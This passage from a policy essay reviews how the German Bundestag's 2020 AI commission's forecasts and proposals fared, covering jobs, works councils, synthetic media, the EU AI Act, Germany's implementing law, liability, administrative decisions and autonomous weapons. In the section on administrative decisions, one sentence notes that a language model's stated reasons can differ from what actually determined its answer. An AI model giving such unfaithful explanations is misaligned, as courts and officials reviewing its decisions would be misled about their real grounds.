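The goal is met in a literal sense, because a German firm can buy translation, images and cloud storage at home, but it has to go abroad for the most capable general models and the chips they run on. The business group had warned that an ethical pioneer would have little success without technical ability, infrastructure and business models that can grow.

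### Tasks, people and the works council

The work group's vision for 2030 was even more optimistic than the business group's. In it, AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed, and many employees under collective agreements got several extra days off a year, called the "AI dividend". Productivity gains funded part of the social insurance system, although the group's members disagreed about a levy on value added.

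The analysis behind the vision was more careful. The commission admitted there was little evidence on how AI affected employment, because few firms used AI and the available studies measured industrial robots or computers in general. Earlier waves of automation had not caused large net job losses, but the commission doubted this would hold again, since AI could affect mental work, which had been fairly resistant to automation. It named call centres, lorry drivers, and clerks who assess customers at banks and insurers as possible cases. It also thought heavy job losses in some places could coincide with a severe shortage of skilled workers in others.

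Three German studies from 2025 approach the question in different ways:

- **A projection.** The Institute for Employment Research (IAB) and two partner institutes modelled the next 15 years with and without greater use of AI. With it, the economy grew by 0.8 percentage points more per year. Total employment hardly changed, but about 1.6 million jobs either disappeared or came into being.
- **A survey of firms.** The ifo Institute asked companies about the next five years. 27.1 per cent expected AI to lead to job cuts, and 5.2 per cent expected it to create jobs.
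- **A study of workers.** Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, used a long-running household survey to compare people in occupations more and less exposed to AI from 2000 to 2020. They found no substantial harm to life satisfaction or mental health. Exposed workers put in about half an hour less a week without losing income.

The half hour is a small part of the AI dividend, but the data end before chatbots arrived. The projection depends on its assumptions about productivity. The ifo figures reflect managers' expectations, which may be wrong, and they count firms rather than jobs, so a few large employers could outweigh many small ones. None of the three shows AI replacing people on a large scale in Germany, but they do not show that the goal is safe either, because if 1.6 million jobs changed, many people would lose theirs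 even if others found new ones.

Of the occupations the commission listed as vulnerable, lorry drivers still have their jobs, but call-centre workers are under pressure. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the travel insurance arm of the Munich insurer Allianz planned to cut 1,500 to 1,800 call-centre jobs because of AI. In this respect the commission's worry about office work was more accurate than its appeal to history.

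#### The update of co-determination

Co-determination gives German employees a legal say in company decisions, mainly through elected works councils. Both groups wanted to update it because the law was written for machines that stayed the same after installation, while a learning system keeps changing. They wanted works councils to have a say from the moment an employer defined a system's purpose, whether or not the system used personal data, and a right to initiate training. In a 2019 survey by the union ver.di, which the commission cited, only 9 per cent of employee representatives reported full involvement in planning the use of AI, and another 23 per cent reported partial involvement.

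Within eight months, parliament passed the Works Council Modernisation Act of June 2021, which requires employers to inform works councils about planned uses of AI. A works council that has to assess an AI system may call in an expert without proving that it needs one, but it must still agree with the employer on the choice of expert and the fee. Councils may also meet by video, as the commission had proposed. The employer or the works council can now ask a conciliation board to mediate on training, but the board cannot impose a solution.

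Parliament adopted the parts of the commission's proposal that gave works councils information and advice, but left out most of what would have given them power. The law did not create a general right of co-determination over AI. In Hamburg, a manufacturer allowed its staff to use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own accounts, and the works council wanted to stop this until it had negotiated terms. The labour court refused in January 2024 because the existing right covers technology that can monitor employees, and this employer could not see who was using the program or when. The commission had wanted works councils to have a say whether or not personal data was involved, which would have covered this case.

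### Machine-written text and synthetic media

The media group expected little of machine-written text. In its results, which the Bundestag published in September 2020, the group described "robot journalism" as software that inserts current names and figures into stock phrases, for instance in weather and sports reports. It said journalists could not delegate research, talks with informants, reportage and committed commentary to algorithms "until further notice". It wanted publishers to label machine-written texts consistently.

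That described the software in German newsrooms well, but GPT-3's news articles had already shown that it was out of date about what machines could write. Hoffmann complained in November 2020 that the commission had found no convincing answers to the questions AI raised for journalism. The criticism was fair, although Hoffmann underestimated the machines as much as the group did.

The commission's "until further notice" judgement held in full for about two years. Since 2023 the Cologne newspaper *Express* has published machine-written articles, checked by editors, under the name Klara Indernach, whose initials are the German abbreviation for AI. The magazine *Die Aktuelle* was less open. In April 2023 it advertised an interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher, who has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013, but a chatbot had made up the answers. The publisher apologised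 and dismissed the editor. The commission's judgement still holds for going somewhere and talking to people, because a language model can write up a conversation with an informant but has trouble gaining the informant's trust.

#### Forgeries and bots

The commission was more accurate about forgery. It wrote that AI could in theory quickly produce large amounts of fake news, as well as pictures and videos that were hardly recognisable as fakes. It recommended an independent body to help newsrooms, police and companies test suspicious material, because the expertise was scattered.

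What the commission had considered possible "in theory" soon happened. Before the federal election of February 2025, the investigative newsroom Correctiv uncovered about a hundred German-language websites that a Russian campaign had prepared for spreading false stories, with much of their content made by AI. The campaign also used forged videos to falsely accuse German politicians of crimes. It is much less clear how many voters believed any of it. Even a widely seen forgery may not change votes, so the spread of this material confirms the commission's forecast about production but not the accompanying fears about democracy.

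The media group was less worried about social bots, programs that pose as people on social networks. It considered it technically "highly unlikely" that a bot could influence a political discussion by constantly posting automatically generated content, because political debates depend on context and their vocabulary keeps changing. Language models have since removed that obstacle. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had language models argue on a Reddit forum where users award points to anyone who changes their mind. The bots posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, and the researchers reported in a draft that the bots were at least three times as persuasive as human users. After protests over the secrecy, the researchers did not publish the study.

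This is weak evidence about elections, since people go to that forum to be persuaded. But it disproves the technical argument, which was the only reason the group gave for its "highly unlikely" judgment. The group also admitted that its experts disagreed widely and that the data were too poor to show how great the threat was, and it would have done better to say only that.

The commission's best media forecast was that AI would, in the medium term, compose music good enough for commercial success. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that it received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34 per cent of all new deliveries. They accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of streams, and Deezer considered most of those streams fraudulent. But a few such songs had reached sales charts by then, the kind of commercial success the commission had predicted.

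### The translation moonshot

The business group also wanted Germany to be proud of two successful "moonshots", or ambitious projects, by 2030. It suggested seamless simultaneous translation and a longer, healthier life through better diagnosis and treatment. In its own vision, the work group also put translation systems for telephone calls near the top of its list of useful AI applications, next to a program that handled travel expenses.

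The telephone part of the prediction came true five years early. In August 2025 Google introduced a phone that translates calls live between English and about ten other languages, including German, in a voice resembling the speaker's. Apple released translation through its earphones in September, and it reached users in the European Union some months later. Meta's research model SeamlessM4T, which its developers described in *Nature* in January 2025, can translate speech in 101 languages into speech in 36.

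Live speech translation is still not "seamless". German often puts the verb at the end of a sentence, so a machine has to wait for it, as a human interpreter does, or guess and risk being wrong. Background noise, dialect and people talking over each other cause further mistakes. These systems are good enough for a holiday or a routine business call in a major language, but a court or a hospital would need them to be more reliable.

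The larger disappointment for the business group would be that Germans so far use simultaneous translation mainly on American devices. Germany had a strong position in this field, because DeepL was already known for its written translations in 2020. At launch in November 2024, DeepL's product for live conversations displayed the translation as text. By the following summer, Google was offering spoken translation in video meetings. Simultaneous translation may well be part of everyday life by 2030, as the business group hoped.

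## Recommendations on regulation and liability, and the laws that followed

Germany had no general law on AI in 2020, but the commission pointed out that data protection, equal treatment and product safety law already applied to AI, and it wanted to build on them. It recommended uniform rules for the whole EU, with requirements only for high-risk uses, so that AI as such would not be treated as suspect. Where AI added a risk, the commission said, lawmakers should extend the existing rules for that field, and the authorities that already supervised medicine, finance or transport should do most of the enforcing.

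The report recommended that public authorities assign a risk class to every learning system they use. This was not disputed, although sorting all AI systems into risk classes in advance was. The stricter rule for the state made sense, since people can't choose another tax office the way they can change banks. The disagreement about everyone else was also narrower than it looked, because a rule for high-risk uses only works if someone decides which uses are high-risk, and that already sorts them into two classes.

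The governing parties took much the same position a few weeks before the report appeared. In the Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), a motion on the European White Paper, the CDU/CSU and SPD wanted rules to depend on the specific use of a system. They rejected a "one-size-fits-all" solution and were sceptical of a central European supervisory body. They also saw a difficulty with their own approach, because a learning system's risks are hard to determine beforehand when nobody can predict all the data and situations it will encounter.

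### A law about intended uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider states in its instructions and advertising. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It placed heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit checks and the marking of exams, and on AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machines and lifts. Providers of chatbots had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system. The draft added no new duties for most other systems.

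The EU's draft AI Act included the uniform European rules and the focus on high-risk uses that the Bundestag's commission had recommended. But it was one law for all fields, and it fixed the risk classes in advance.

ChatGPT had no intended purpose of this kind. People used it for homework, contracts and computer code, and other companies soon built the underlying models into their own products. In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, the member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Act. That position mentioned general-purpose AI but left the details of the duties to a later legal act.

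The 2021 draft could have left the original developer of a model without duties. Suppose an American company trains a chatbot model, a software firm in Munich builds it into a program that ranks job applicants, and a hospital uses the program to hire nurses. The Munich firm would have had to manage the risks, check the training data, document the system and make human oversight possible. The hospital would have had to follow the instructions and watch for problems. The American company would have had no duties, because it never intended its model for recruitment.

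If the model had learned from its training text to rank applicants with Turkish names lower, the Munich firm might notice this in tests and try to correct it, but it could not inspect the training data or retrain the model. Other firms that use the same model to mark exams or assess borrowers would each have to discover the flaw themselves. The Bundestag's commission had also based its requirements on how a system is used, so its recommendations would have left the same gap.

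### Germany, France and Italy object

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the makers of foundation models, large models that others build on. That November, when the negotiations were nearly over, Germany, France and Italy opposed these duties in a joint paper. They wanted to regulate the application of AI rather than the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models publish a description of each model and follow a code of conduct, initially without sanctions.

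Germany had a new coalition by then, but its position was still close to that of September 2020. The three governments feared that untested rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The worry was reasonable, since these companies had a fraction of OpenAI's money. But the proposal would have shifted the burden to firms that use other developers' models, which include most German companies that work with AI. The Munich firm, for example, would have been legally responsible for a model it could not inspect.

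The negotiators agreed on a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who places a new general-purpose AI model on the European market has had to document it, give the firms that build on it information about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The American company in the example therefore has to tell the Munich firm what the model can and cannot do, but it does not have to remove the bias.

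Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. Their makers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text, two to make the prediction and four to correct the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

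A developer can calculate whether a model will exceed the threshold before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the threshold is a crude measure of danger. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model in several tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used about 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. That training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is harmless.

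The three governments got their code of practice, but its role differs from the one they had proposed. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, but the Act's duties also bind companies that refuse to sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models centrally, an arrangement close to the one the Bundestag's governing parties were sceptical of in 2020. One specialised office is the better choice for models that a handful of companies sell in every member state.

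### The omnibus

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. Germany was one of the main countries pushing for change. At a summit in Berlin the day before the proposal, it and France had called for a one-year delay, and in spring 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz demanded that industrial AI be largely exempted from the Act.

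The changes were in place when the next stage of the Act began on 2 August 2026. Guides for businesses, such as Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026), had to explain what now applied and what the omnibus had postponed.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
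| Chatbots must identify themselves | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the recruitment example, the American company now has duties under the Act, but because of the delay, the high-risk rules will not bind the Munich firm and the hospital until the end of 2027. Data protection and equal treatment law still apply to them, as they did in 2020.

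Besides changing the date for machinery, the omnibus moves it to the part of the Act for products that remain mainly under their own safety law, as the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a committee report of 10 June, explains. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation. The Bundestag's commission had recommended this kind of sector-specific regulation, and German machine builders had lobbied for the change. It spares them a second set of procedures, but it also means a long wait for the AI requirements.

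### The German implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country has to name the authorities that enforce it. The deadline for this was 2 August 2025, according to the government's bill in the Bundestag, and Germany missed it by almost a year. The digital committee approved the bill with the votes of the CDU/CSU and SPD coalition. The AfD and the Greens voted against it, and The Left abstained. The Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June 2026, and in July the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, let it proceed, as Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reported. The law took effect on 29 July.

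The Federal Network Agency, known until then mainly as the regulator of telephone and electricity networks, is now the central authority. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), as the agency is called in German, it coordinates the others, takes complaints from the public and runs a "sandbox" in which small firms can test AI under supervision. The Bundestag's commission had asked for such experimental spaces. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) divides the supervision as follows:

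- **Regulated products** stay with the authorities that already check them.
- **Banks and insurers** answer to the financial regulator BaFin for AI directly connected with their regulated business.
- **State authorities and the media** come under bodies that the federal states choose.
- **Police, border control, migration and the courts** come under a special chamber at the Federal Network Agency, as far as they use high-risk AI.
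- **Everything else**, including recruitment, falls to the Federal Network Agency itself.

This is largely the model the 2020 report recommended. In a speech to parliament, published on the Bundesregierung's website, the digital ministry defended it by arguing that the existing authorities should remain responsible. The law had to fill a gap in the recommendation. No existing authority was responsible for checking recruitment software, so a purely sectoral system would have left one of the most sensitive uses of AI without a supervisor.

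Critics criticized the law from opposite sides. In the committee, the AfD complained of 43 new posts at the agency, 49 million euros in extra costs a year and responsibilities spread across six federal and 16 state authorities. The Greens found the supervision too weak and short of resources. The Left doubted that the special chamber was independent, because its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency. The law forbids them to take instructions in this role, but they still hold both positions. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, who had sat on the Bundestag's commission, called the arrangement pragmatic, but in Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* she warned of a patchwork if the 16 states apply the rules differently. The government must evaluate the structure within 18 months and again within three years.

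The "Algorithmen-TÜV" that the SPD wanted has not been introduced for recruitment. The Munich firm will be allowed to certify its own program, and the Federal Network Agency can check it afterwards.

### Liability

In 2020, the commission considered existing liability law fundamentally suited to compensating people for damage from AI and saw no urgent need for special rules. According to the Bundestag's summary, it also advised that standards for AI should make the processes inside a system traceable, so that people could prove in court what had gone wrong.

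Liability for harm caused by AI can be difficult to prove. Under German law, a victim usually has to show that someone acted carelessly and that this caused the damage. With a learning system, the victim may not know what the system did or why. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with this. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a duty of care and that the system's output had caused the damage, the court could also have presumed that the breach had led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely. The company could then have tried to disprove it.

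Industry associations considered the directive unnecessary on top of the AI Act, and several governments were unenthusiastic. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that autumn.

Its companion proposal was adopted in October 2024 as the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law that makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the old law. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise later through updates or further learning under their control. Courts can order the disclosure of evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the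 technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim's account is likely to be true. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products sold from then on.

These events support only part of the commission's view. The EU still has no separate liability law for AI, and the commission was right that it could wait for one. But the withdrawal reflects a political deadlock and does not show that victims get compensation under the old rules. The product liability rules did need an overhaul, largely because of software. The advice about traceability was sensible, but large language models are harder to trace than most of the systems the commission had looked at.

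A nurse whom the hospital rejected because of the biased ranking would gain little from the new directive. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or the salary she missed out on. She could sue the hospital under the General Equal Treatment Act if she had some evidence of discrimination. The abandoned directive could have helped her get that evidence from the Munich firm.

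### Labels for chatbots

One of the 21 union demands Schröder checked was that anyone who uses chatbots must always disclose it, and he marked this demand as met. The report's summary is less strict, making the duty to inform citizens about AI depend on how critical the context is.

The AI Act is closer to the unions' wording. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The rule for newspapers is weaker than the consistent labelling the commission's media group wanted. Publishers must label machine-written texts on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed them and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception would cover the edited Klara Indernach articles in *Express*.

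### AI in administrative decisions

The commission distinguished official decisions by whether the official has discretion. Where the law prescribes the result once certain facts are established, a computer may decide alone if a statute allows it. The commission ruled out opaque learning systems for decisions in which officials must weigh the circumstances, because courts must be able to review those decisions (Schröder and Röspel).

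The commission found it harder to judge software that only advises an official. If officials nearly always follow the advice, the software is in effect making the decision, and its use might require its own law. The commission therefore recommended research into how often officials disagree with the advice.

In January 2026 a government commission on reforming the welfare state reopened the question of discretionary decisions by proposing to use AI for them too. Members of the Bundestag objected in a motion that nobody may be able to trace how such systems reach their results. They cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring program.

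The commission's objection still holds, though there are arguments for the proposal. Welfare offices are overloaded, two officials can treat the same hardship differently, and language models can write out reasons for a decision, which the neural networks of 2020 mostly could not. But experiments have shown that a model's stated reasons can differ from what actually determined its answer. In that case, a court would be examining a plausible text instead of the grounds for the decision.

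In August 2026 the AfD asked which parts of the federal administration were unsuitable for decisions based largely on AI. The government's reply, in the Bundestag's *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), names none and refers to existing law and to guidelines for the ministries. The government does require officials to check AI results and keep the process traceable in the files. When asked how it prevents them from simply approving AI suggestions, it cited the AI Act's article on human oversight.

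In an inquiry to the government, The Left complained that by early 2024 the federal administration was using more than 200 AI applications without the risk-class model that the commission and others had recommended. The AI Act now classifies some of these applications, but only according to its own list of uses.

### Autonomous weapons

The commission wanted the government to work for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, in a way that included as many states as possible. The project group on government agreed that such weapons should be outlawed but disagreed on whether Germany should push for negotiations on a binding ban. Supporters could argue that declarations do not stop anyone. The argument against was that a treaty without the major military powers would bind only the countries least likely to build the weapons.

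There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states, including Germany, voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on them, while Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The main negotiations, in Geneva, work by consensus, so a single country can block them. The EU's AI Act does not cover these weapons because it exempts military systems.

Germany is meanwhile buying weapons that are closer to full autonomy. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of attack drones that use AI to navigate and recognise targets, made by the German companies Helsing and Stark. A soldier is supposed to authorise each attack. But jamming can cut a drone's radio link, as it constantly does in Ukraine, which gives armies a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack alone.
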